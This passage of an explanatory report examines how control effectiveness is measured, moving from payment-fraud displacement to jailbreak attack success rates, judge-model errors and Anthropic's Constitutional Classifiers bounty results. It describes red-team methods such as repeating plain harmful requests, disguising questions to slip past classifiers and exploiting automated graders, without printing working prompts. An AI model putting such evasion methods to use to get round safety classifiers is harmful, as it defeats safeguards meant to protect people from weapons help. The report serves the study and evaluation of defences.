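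The fraud rate can fall when measured by value but rise when measured by number of transfers. According to the EBA and ECB, the value of instant bank transfers in the countries with full data grew by 74% over three years and the value of fraud in them by 59%, so the share of money lost to fraud fell. Over the same period, the number of instant transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%, so a transfer became about 39% more likely to be fraudulent.

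The increase in total fraud came mostly from bank transfers, where fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4%. The share of transfer fraud in which a fraudster tricked the payer into sending the money rose from 65% to 74%. By these figures, losses from deceived payers grew by about 41% in a year, and all other transfer fraud fell by about 8%. Authentication does little against deception because the customer is the one who enters the code. The EBA (2025) concludes that authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, and that manipulation of payers needs new measures.

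The trend seems to have continued in 2025, at least in the euro area. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports, from central bank figures, that the value of fraudulent transfers rose by around 15% in the second half of the year from a year earlier, while card fraud fell slightly.

A before-and-after study that looked only at stolen passwords and card details would miss this growth in deception. Attributing all of the growth to authentication would also be a mistake. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* summarises a review in which the European Payments Council, an industry body, says that generative AI has made impersonation more convincing and that instant payments help criminals move money quickly. Deception might have grown for those reasons even without the change in the law.

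### Payments with and without authentication

Comparing authenticated and unauthenticated payments from the same year avoids the effect of changes over time, but it gives opposite results for cards and bank transfers. In 2024, unauthenticated card payments within the EEA had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones. For bank transfers, authenticated payments had the higher rate.

The EBA and ECB attribute the second result to the kinds of transfer that are exempt. Many are payments between a customer's own accounts or go through secure corporate systems, and fraudsters have little chance of profiting from either. Transfers through the corporate systems had a fraud rate of around 0.0001%, a tenth of the rate for all transfers. Because banks apply authentication to the larger and riskier payments, comparing fraud rates for authenticated and exempt transfers is a poor test of whether authentication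 works.

The card result has the same weakness, even though it points in the expected direction. Unauthenticated card payments include contactless purchases in shops, where fraud was close to zero, and online payments initiated by merchants, where it was 0.12% in the second half of 2024. An invented example shows how mixing them can distort the comparison:

| | Fraud rate without authentication | Fraud rate with authentication | Cut |
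|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | 0.004% | 0.002% | 50% |
| Online | 0.120% | 0.040% | 67% |
| Both together | 0.027% | 0.021% | 23% |

The last row assumes that 80% of unauthenticated spending and half of authenticated spending are in shops. Authentication cuts fraud by at least half in each channel but by only 23% in the combined figures, because most of the unauthenticated payments were already low-risk.

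Comparing each channel separately would remove this distortion, but some others would remain. For some online payments, a provider may skip authentication if it assesses the risk as low. These payments would have had less fraud anyway, so the comparison understates how much authentication reduces fraud. Displacement has the opposite effect. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments likely to be exempt, which would raise fraud among unauthenticated payments and make authentication look more effective than it is. The same error occurs in an A/B test when fraudsters move to the group with the weaker defence.

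The EBA and ECB report that card payments to recipients outside the EEA, where authentication may not be compulsory, had a fraud rate about 17 times that of domestic ones. They take this and other comparisons to suggest that the European authentication rules have helped. But fraud was also much higher outside the EEA among payments that did use authentication, so something other than authentication must explain part of the gap. The rules may also have pushed some fraud outside the EEA, and the comparison counts any such fraud as evidence that they worked.

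### Subtracting the fraud that moved

To estimate what a control achieved overall, an analyst needs to know how much fraud there would have been in every channel without it. The net amount prevented is then

Net fraud prevented = fall in the protected channel − rise in other channels caused by the control

Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the control, which isn't the same as what happened before it. Take an invented country that introduces chip cards, with annual losses in millions of euros:

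| Channel | Before chips | After chips | Expected after, without chips | Effect of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards in shops | 100 | 20 | 100 | −80 |
| Remote card fraud | 50 | 95 | 70 | +25 |
| Deceived payers | 20 | 45 | 35 | +10 |
| Total | 170 | 160 | 205 | −45 |

The best estimate is that chips prevented €45 million of fraud a year. Measuring counterfeiting alone would give €80 million, but €35 million of that fraud moved elsewhere. A before-and-after comparison of total losses would give €10 million, because it would also subtract the €35 million by which other fraud would have grown even without chips.

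That estimate depends on the fourth column, which nobody can observe. If remote fraud would have reached €90 million without chips, then chips displaced only €5 million into remote fraud and the net gain is €65 million. If it would have reached €60 million, the net gain is €35 million. An honest report would give that whole range.

An analyst could base the fourth column on a similar country that introduced chips later. However, criminals can copy cards in one country and use them in another, so the later adopter may receive some of the displaced fraud. Its losses would then be too high to use as a forecast and would make the control look better than it was. The control can also reduce fraud in other channels. Stein and colleagues argue that defenders stop attacks by making them unprofitable, and a gang that gives up altogether stops committing remote fraud too.

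Displacement also changes who loses the money. According to the EBA and ECB, customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud and around 85% of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. If the same shares applied in the invented country, customers would save €30.4 million from the fall in counterfeiting but lose €18 million to the fraud that moved. They would save about €12 million overall, and banks, merchants and others who share the losses would save the other €33 million.

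## Comparing attack success rates for language models

Someone who asks a language model for a dangerous answer and gets it has no reason to report it, so testers have to decide which answers count as successful attacks. They also have to decide how many tries an attacker gets. Either decision can change the measured success rate by more than a new defence does.

A jailbreak is a text input that gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Red teams originally collected examples of failures, and for that purpose one successful attack is enough. Many now also measure how often attacks succeed, and use the rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new defence works. Chouldechova and colleagues mainly criticise this use of success rates.

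### Two conditions for comparing rates

They call the two conditions conceptual coherence, meaning that the underlying quantities are comparable, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its own quantity accurately. A medical trial would fail the first condition if it compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one. The new treatment could look better even if it did nothing. Recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because the trial would still be comparing two different things.

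A comparison between two models can be invalid even if both take the same test, for instance if one model's training data included the test's requests. A comparison can also be valid when the tests differ. To compare toxic speech in English and French, testers need different material for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

The current-attack comparison can use a different attack on each defence because both success rates estimate the best an attacker can do with the same budget.

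### One success in 392 responses

In most jailbreak tests, each attack goal is a harmful request from a fixed list. The attack success rate is the share of goals achieved in at least one try, so testers can raise it by allowing more tries for each request.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. The new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31. For the new method, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses to each request, used a scoring program to pick the most promising, and checked whether that one succeeded. They collected only one response per request for the older method. The 0.89 rate is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeded.

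If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a method works once in a hundred tries, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The method would therefore score higher than 0.89 if any success in 392 attempts counts, but only 0.01 if it is scored on a single attempt. The two published rates don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method 392 attempts as well.

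The same arithmetic applies to defences. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success against an old defence and a 0.5% chance against a new one, whatever the request:

| Tries per request | Old defence | New defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.5 points |
| 50 | 63.6% | 22.2% | 41.4 points |
| 392 | 100.0% | 86.0% | 14.0 points |

If a company tested the new defence with 50 tries but copied the old defence's single-try rate from an earlier report, it would conclude that the new one was 11 times worse. Testing both defences with the same number of tries prevents that mistake, but the measured improvement still depends on the number chosen. In all three rows, an attacker needs four times as many tries per success against the new defence, an average of 200 instead of 50.

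Requests differ in difficulty, so testers can't calculate a 50-try success rate from the single-try rate alone. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 20% of the time. If the first always answers the same 20 requests out of 100 and never answers the others, its rate stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. If the second has a 20% chance of answering any request on each try, its rate after 50 tries is almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the 2023 experiment under many model settings because the original logs weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates. The single-response rate stayed near 0.2 for most settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 responses varied much more.

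Repetition can also lower a reported rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it keeps working when testers repeat it. Raising the number of repeats from one to ten can cut the rate sharply, because some successes were luck. If an attack works half the time, it has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all ten.

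Studies also differ in whether they use one jailbreak for every request or the strongest jailbreak for each. The same choice arises with image classifiers, between the strongest single attack and the strongest attack on each image. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find, measures something different from either.

Attacks that make the same number of tries can have different budgets. Some methods use a lot of computing to prepare one try, while others make many tries that each need little computing, and a provider may notice an account that sends hundreds of similar requests. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend that testers fix either the attacker's budget or the success rate and compare the other. They say that if neither is fixed, a comparison often means little unless one method is better in every respect.

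### Repeating the plain request

An attacker can also send the original request many times unaltered. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from a study in which Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries per request, but their baseline was a single response to the plain request. On the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the baseline success rate was 0.31 and the best method's was 0.88.

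When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Most of the 17 methods had scored below 0.6 on that model. The best jailbreak may therefore have added little to what an attacker could get by repeating a plain request.

Chouldechova and colleagues warn that 0.83 and 0.88 aren't directly comparable, because they used a different judge from the earlier study, though they expect the two judges to agree on most answers. It is also slightly uncertain which model they tested, since they name the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in their main text but the 13-billion one in their appendix. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about how current models respond to repetition. It is better evidence that a single plain request is a poor baseline for a 50-try attack.

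Measuring a defence requires giving the undefended model as many tries as the defended one, on the same requests, with the same settings and the same judge. Suppose attacks on the undefended model succeed 31% of the time with one try and 83% with 50 tries, and a new defence reduces the 50-try rate to 31%. The defence prevents more than half of the successes, but it would seem to do nothing if its 50-try rate were compared with the undefended model's single-try rate. The attacks on both models should include plain repetition, since a defence might block every elaborate jailbreak in the test and still fail against somebody who keeps asking.

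The requests may not measure what testers want to measure. All 160 were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it for one, clearly not for two, and that the other seven were borderline. A new defence that stopped refusing harmless questions would look less safe than the old one on a list like this.

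### How errors by the judge change the rate

The judge is usually another language model, and it misses some harmful answers and counts some harmless ones as successes. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it counts as successes. This FPR is different from a defence's false-positive rate.

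Suppose half of 100 answers are harmful. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% will count 45 of the 50 harmful answers and 15 of the 50 harmless ones, so it will report a success rate of 60%. In general, for one response per request,

Expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems that appear to differ in safety. The judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in the table follow from that accuracy and the two measured rates.

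| | TPR | FPR | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse only because the judge uses a lower threshold for labelling its answers harmful. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems would not reveal this problem.

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on the old and new defences, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

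Measured gain = (TPR − FPR) × true gain

If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% in both measurements, a true gain of 40 points would appear as 24. Such errors shrink the gain but can't turn it into a loss, as long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. If the error rates differ between the measurements, they can produce a false gain or make a real one look like a loss.

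False positives also accumulate with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will have a measured success rate of 39% after 50 tries and 98% after 392. But the errors may be concentrated on a few requests, so the inflation could be much smaller. Such errors may account for some of the 0.83 for repeated plain requests and some of the 0.88. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends checking the whole procedure for selecting and counting responses, since a judge that does well on single answers may do badly when used to find one success among hundreds.

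### When old and new defences produce different answers

A new defence often changes how a model writes. Imagine an old defence that makes the model refuse in one sentence, and a new one that lets it give the safe part of an answer. A judge will rarely mistake a flat refusal for a harmful answer, but it may be less sure about a page of general chemistry. Suppose the new defence halves the true success rate:

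| | True rate | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old defence | 20% | 90% | 2% | 19.6% |
| New defence | 10% | 90% | 15% | 22.5% |

By the measured rates, the new defence is slightly worse.

Errors of this kind have occurred in real tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often counted one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. When the same study tested an attack on two other Claude models, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the judge.

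Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found biases of up to 24% across models and up to 25% for particular attacks. When judges disagree, comparing them with human labels can show which one is wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels and found that judges validated on one model's answers became less accurate on other models and defences.

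A defence can also look better than it is because it resembles the judge. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a defence uses the judge itself to filter the model's answers. Only answers that the judge classifies as safe get through, so the measured attack success rate is zero however many harmful answers the judge misses.

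Testers can correct for errors if they know the judge's TPR and FPR on each defence:

True rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, the correct value. Somebody has to read answers from both defences to estimate the error rates. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for any new attack or defence. That sample is large enough to catch a large bias but not to correct it precisely. If 50 of the 100 are harmless and the judge flags 15 of them, the estimated FPR is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. The corrected rate for system B could then be from about 37% to 59%, even if the TPR were known exactly.

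### Simpler tests

Several position papers from 2025 argue that the usual tests have too many sources of error to show whether defences are improving. Beyer and colleagues point out that commonly used lists contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some studies use 40 or 50. If attackers succeed on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. If two defences are tested on separate lists of 150 requests, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Testing both on the same requests usually narrows that margin.

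Small differences in software can also change an attack's success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable versions of the code, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Removing the model's system prompt lowered it to 47%. An old defence's published rate may therefore differ from a new defence's by 14 points even if both protect equally well, so it is safest to run both again with the same code.

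*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrower tests. Researchers could train a model to keep a secret key and count an attack as successful if the model reveals it, which requires no judge. Or they could test only whether an attacker can get the model to use slurs. Slurs are much easier to detect than harm in general, so a simple judge is enough.

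Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to use open models and shared leaderboards, because companies change their models without notice. If a company's model resists an attack that worked last year, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the company added a filter for that attack. They suggest that companies offer researchers fixed versions for a guaranteed period, which would also keep old defences available as baselines.

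Rando and colleagues distinguish between showing that a deployed product is dangerous, which doesn't require an exact definition of harm, and testing whether one defensive method is better than another, which requires a precise problem. They see little hope for the vague problems if researchers can't make progress on precise ones.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that success on a simplified test may give a false sense of security. Real attackers face a whole system that filters inputs and outputs and monitors users, and they may find a way in that the test leaves out. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours or the weather changed. People have also found simple weaknesses in language models that automated attacks had missed. Simplified tests may also become obsolete quickly as models improve.

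Shared leaderboards have the same weakness as fixed attack suites for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues still considered adaptive attacks crucial, but they expected few outsiders to run them on language models because of the cost. Eight months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* presented such attacks, which raised most of the low success rates first reported for the defences.

Beyer and colleagues also present the case for continuing to use imperfect tests. Small lists let researchers with little computing power try ideas quickly, and can still reveal a large effect. Automated judges are the only practical way to grade millions of answers, and they are improving. Other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly despite flawed measures.

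Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than older ones, but they distinguish the average attack from the worst one. A new defence can stop most attacks on a list, which greatly reduces the measured success rate, and still fail against a determined attacker. They believe models have improved against average attacks but barely against the worst.

Simple tests suit some defences better than others. If a training method teaches a model to keep to any rule, testers can use the secret-key test to compare it with an older method, giving attackers the same number of tries against each, with almost no judging errors. The ranking may not carry over to dangerous requests, so testers would have to check it on a smaller set of realistic ones. The secret-key test doesn't work for filters that recognise discussion of weapons, because a secret key contains none. To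 compare those filters, testers need realistic requests and somebody qualified to read the answers.

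## Successive generations of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built filters called Constitutional Classifiers and has paid people to attack several versions of them. The filters are language models that read a user's conversation with Claude and cut it off if it gives dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* how they made the first ones. They wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow or block, and had a language model without safety training write example requests and answers of each kind. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second works while Claude is still writing, so it can stop an answer partway through.

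### The 2025 bounty and its undefended baselines

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it and estimate that 183 actively participated. The testers received ten questions about CBRN weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that would make Claude answer all ten. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safety training.

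None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, after an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). But nine reports succeeded on at least seven, so the finding depends on how many questions a method must cover to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their grades suggested, because testers had mostly exploited the grading. They also excluded one report that seemed to succeed on all ten, because it relied on a software fault rather than a weakness in the classifiers. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the classifiers, though a real attacker would still have had the answers.

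The prototype was too strict to use, as it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Nobody in the programme attacked Claude without the classifiers under the same terms, so Sharma and colleagues estimated the undefended baseline in two other ways. They reran a sample of the testers' prompts with and without the classifiers. They also generated jailbreaks automatically and tried them on a later version that covered only chemical weapons. In both cases the baseline was Claude with its ordinary safety training.

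| Attacks | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Fall | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' prompts, prototype | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points | 96% |
| Generated jailbreaks, later version | 86% | 4.4% | 81.6 points | 95% |

The two baselines differ so much because the researchers got the attacks in different ways. The testers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers, and then even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. For the generated jailbreaks, the researchers threw out any that failed on a model without safety training, which raised the baseline. Neither baseline estimates how often people would succeed if they set out to attack an unguarded Claude. With no classifiers to avoid, they would probably do much better than 14%.

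The later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%, but the bounty testers never attacked that version. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full CBRN rules, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

In February 2025, people attacked a chemical-weapons version in a public demonstration. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The prototype's survival in its own test does not show that it was safer, because the demonstration used different questions and its automatic grader gave participants faster feedback than real attackers would get.

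### Rebuilding the old system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided relying only on the 2025 figures. They built their own version of the two-classifier design, which they call the last generation, and had people attack it and three successors:

- The exchange classifier replaces both old classifiers with one that reads Claude's answer together with the user's request.
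- The two-stage system checks everything with a cheap classifier and sends about 10% of traffic on to a stronger one.
- The production system uses a linear probe for the first check. This is a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally while writing, so it costs almost nothing extra. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block.

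Rebuilding a baseline lets researchers match settings that differed in the original publication. Cunningham and colleagues set the previous generation's classifier and the exchange classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the exchange classifier then refused about half as much as the previous generation's, so its better results in the attack tests weren't due to being stricter.

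Testers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight, again with at least half the score of an unguarded model. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of these attacks that testers found per thousand queries.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Found per thousand queries |
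|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The rate is 53% lower for the exchange classifier than for the previous generation, and 73% lower for the production system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the exchange classifier cut successful attempts "by more than half" and that the production system is substantially more robust.

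### Testing the differences

These percentages rest on very few vulnerabilities. An exact test shows how easily chance could produce them. Suppose that the last generation and the exchange classifier are equally easy to break, and that every query has the same small chance of finding a vulnerability. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The probability that two or fewer would do so is

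P(0) + P(1) + P(2) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 ≈ 0.25

where P(k) = C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, and C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 15. Two equally robust systems would therefore produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The same calculation works for the others:

| Compared with the last generation | Vulnerabilities | Queries | One-sided probability |
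|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.11 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.15 |
| All three successors together | 8 | 993,000 | 0.045 |

None of the three successors passes the usual 5% threshold on its own. The two-stage system comes closest because it received far more queries, although its rate is no lower than the exchange classifier's. When pooled, the three just pass, which is some evidence that reading requests and answers together helps. But an analyst who pools three different systems after seeing the counts should be cautious about a result so close to the threshold.

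The 95% confidence interval for the production system's true rate runs from under 1% of the last generation's rate to about 1.8 times it. Even if testers had found nothing in its 198,000 queries, the probability of getting such a good result by chance would have been 0.04. The counts provide no evidence that the production system is harder to break than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system, since chance alone would give it as good a result about half the time.

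Settling the matter would take much more testing. If a new defence halves the true rate and both systems get the same number of queries, researchers need to find roughly 55 to 60 vulnerabilities across both to have an 80% chance of passing the 5% threshold. At the last generation's rate, that would take about two million queries on each system. A successful defence makes this harder because it leaves fewer vulnerabilities to count.

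### Whether queries measure effort

The exact test assumes that a thousand queries represent the same effort against every system, which is doubtful because testers can put very different amounts of work into a query. In a separate test for information leaks, Anthropic's automated attacker Anvil found its first substantial weakness after 435 queries, while human experts needed about 102,200, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report.

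The test also treats the 13 vulnerabilities as independent. If one tester found several of them by varying a single idea, there were fewer than 13 independent discoveries, and the test overstates the evidence against the last generation.

Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from users whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using their access for something else. This rule could make a more selective system's discovery rate look too high. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 queries, of which one system refuses 600 and a more selective system would refuse 400. All 10,000 count towards the first system's total, but none count towards the second's.

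### What else changed between the systems

Cunningham and colleagues changed several parts of the test as they went along.

| | Last generation | Exchange classifier | Two-stage | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four replaced | Four replaced |
| Largest bounty | Under $35,000 | Under $35,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
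| Access | Used up credits | Used up credits | No credits needed | No credits needed |
| Example questions and grading criteria | No | No | Yes | Yes |

These changes affect the results in different directions. Larger bounties and example questions should have made the testers more effective, so the later systems may be better than their discovery rates indicate. Testers who returned from an earlier round would also have had more practice. But testers who no longer used up credits may have sent more careless queries, which would lower the discovery rate. Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that covered fewer questions, so some testers may not have submitted an attack that worked on six of the eight, although it would have counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

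Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 affected their comparison much, because Sharma and colleagues had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. In the 2025 replay, ordinary safety training lowered the attack success rate only from 16% to 14%, while the classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. These results are fair evidence that a model's own refusals matter less than the classifiers.

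But the guarded model's ability can also matter. An attack may get past a classifier and still fail because the disguise makes Claude worse at the task. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. A more capable model might lose less accuracy, which would make the same classifier easier to defeat. If so, the exchange classifier was tested under harder conditions, and the comparison understates its advantage.

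### Discovery times and outside experts

Cunningham and colleagues also report how long testers said their successful attacks took. The four attacks on the previous generation that worked on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the production system took 30 hours.

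Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time among the four systems. That comparison favours the system with the fewest discoveries. If successful attacks took an average of 30 hours and their times followed an exponential distribution, the fastest of 13 would take 2.3 hours on average, while the fastest of one would take 30. The researchers warn that discovery times depend heavily on how much testing each system received, so they use the discovery rate as their main measure. The times also exclude the hours spent by testers who tried and failed. In the production test, all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours to find that one vulnerability.

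No bounty tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions for either the two-stage or the production system. The two-stage result seems stronger, because testers had sent it nearly three times as many queries. By the same exact test, a system as robust as the last generation would show no such attacks by chance 9% of the time with the two-stage system's number of queries, and 37% of the time with the production system's.

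Yet Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty testers' failure to find one in 569,000 queries was therefore better evidence of their own ability than of what the best available attackers could do. The paper reports no equivalent expert attack on the production system, so that system's clean record is weaker evidence than it may seem.

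### Refusals and computing cost

The production system's other advantages also depend on the baseline. Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 publication to 0.05%. The fall is much smaller when compared with the rebuilt previous generation, and refusals rose compared with the other two systems.

| Production system compared with | Refusals | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
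| 2025 published version | 0.38% to 0.05%, a fall of 87% | 23.7% extra to about 1% extra |
| Rebuilt last generation | 0.073% to 0.050%, a fall of 32% | About 29 times cheaper |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% to 0.050%, a rise of 32% | About 40 times cheaper |
| Two-stage | 0.036% to 0.050%, a rise of 39% | About 8 times cheaper |

The 0.38% is a poor baseline for the 0.05%. It is the increase in refusals over Claude without classifiers, on rules about chemical weapons only, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that a broader CBRN system refused. The increase also amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it was not statistically significant. The rebuilt system is a better baseline because it covers the same subjects as the system with the 0.05% rate, though its refusals come from a different model's traffic at a different time.

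The abstract of the 2026 paper reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier. That classifier used 50% more compute than the previous generation, so part of the reduction reverses an increase the researchers had just introduced. A company still running the previous generation would reduce its compute 29-fold.

Part of that saving did not come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues trained the later classifiers from newer models and made their software more efficient, and they found that the updated second-stage classifier alone cut costs threefold. If the last generation could have had the same threefold saving, the production system would be only about ten times cheaper. Anthropic also calculated the two percentages for different guarded models, the 1% for traffic on Opus 4 and the 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus is more expensive to use, so the same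 classifier would add a smaller percentage to its cost.

### Keeping test attackers out of training

Testing every design with live attackers would be slow, so Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red teaming. They used only exchanges from testers whose attempts were not in the classifiers' training data.

Putting all of a tester's exchanges in either the training set or the test set is stricter than just ensuring that no exchange appears in both. A tester often sends hundreds of variations on one idea, so splitting them between the sets would inflate the results, much as splitting a malware family does. By separating the testers, Cunningham and colleagues measured how well a classifier works against people whose exchanges it wasn't trained on. Two testers may still have copied the same trick from the internet, so it could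 appear in both sets.

However, stored attacks do not change in response to a new defence. The linear probe let through about 1.4% of them and did almost as well as the stronger external classifier, but the testers presumably wrote the attacks without a probe in mind.

The researchers also chose the classifier weights in each combination that gave the lowest success rate on the same attacks used to test it, which will tend to make the combinations look more effective than they are. The effect is probably small for the best combination, which joined the probe to the stronger classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

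All the classifiers in this test were matched to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. A chemist might therefore find the probe stricter, even though the average user would notice no difference.

### Later tests by other people

American and British government teams have also attacked Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the teams found a range of weaknesses before and after deployment, and that the company's engineers used the findings to improve the safeguards. This is good for security but makes results harder to compare, because the defence changes between tests.

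UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, later developed an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for both Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter OpenAI uses with GPT-5. The jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions not used to develop them. This is strong evidence that the deployed classifiers could be broken, but someone would have to run the attack on both older and newer classifiers with the same budget to find out whether the newer ones are harder to break.

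*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), conducted outside Anthropic, tried 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories with four families of automated attack. Static disguises almost always failed, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. The study tested whole models, so its results don't separate the classifiers' contribution from that of safety training.

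Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, has also outperformed people. According to 智东西, it found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 comparisons on biological questions and matched them in the other. In one bounty for a biological classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for only one of eight questions. Anthropic reported these results about its own product, and outsiders would need to check them. If they hold, a bounty programme that finds few jailbreaks is weak evidence that a classifier is hard to break.

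Even an accurate count of universal jailbreaks omits narrower ones that can still be serious. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The company described a jailbreak that had prompted action by the US government as potentially narrow and non-universal. That jailbreak was evidently serious, though it may have had nothing to do with the CBRN classifiers.

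### A parallel trial

To separate the defence's effect from everything else that changed, researchers could test the old and new systems at the same time:

1. Use both systems to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The production probe was built for that model's internal calculations, while the last generation only reads text and could guard it without new training.
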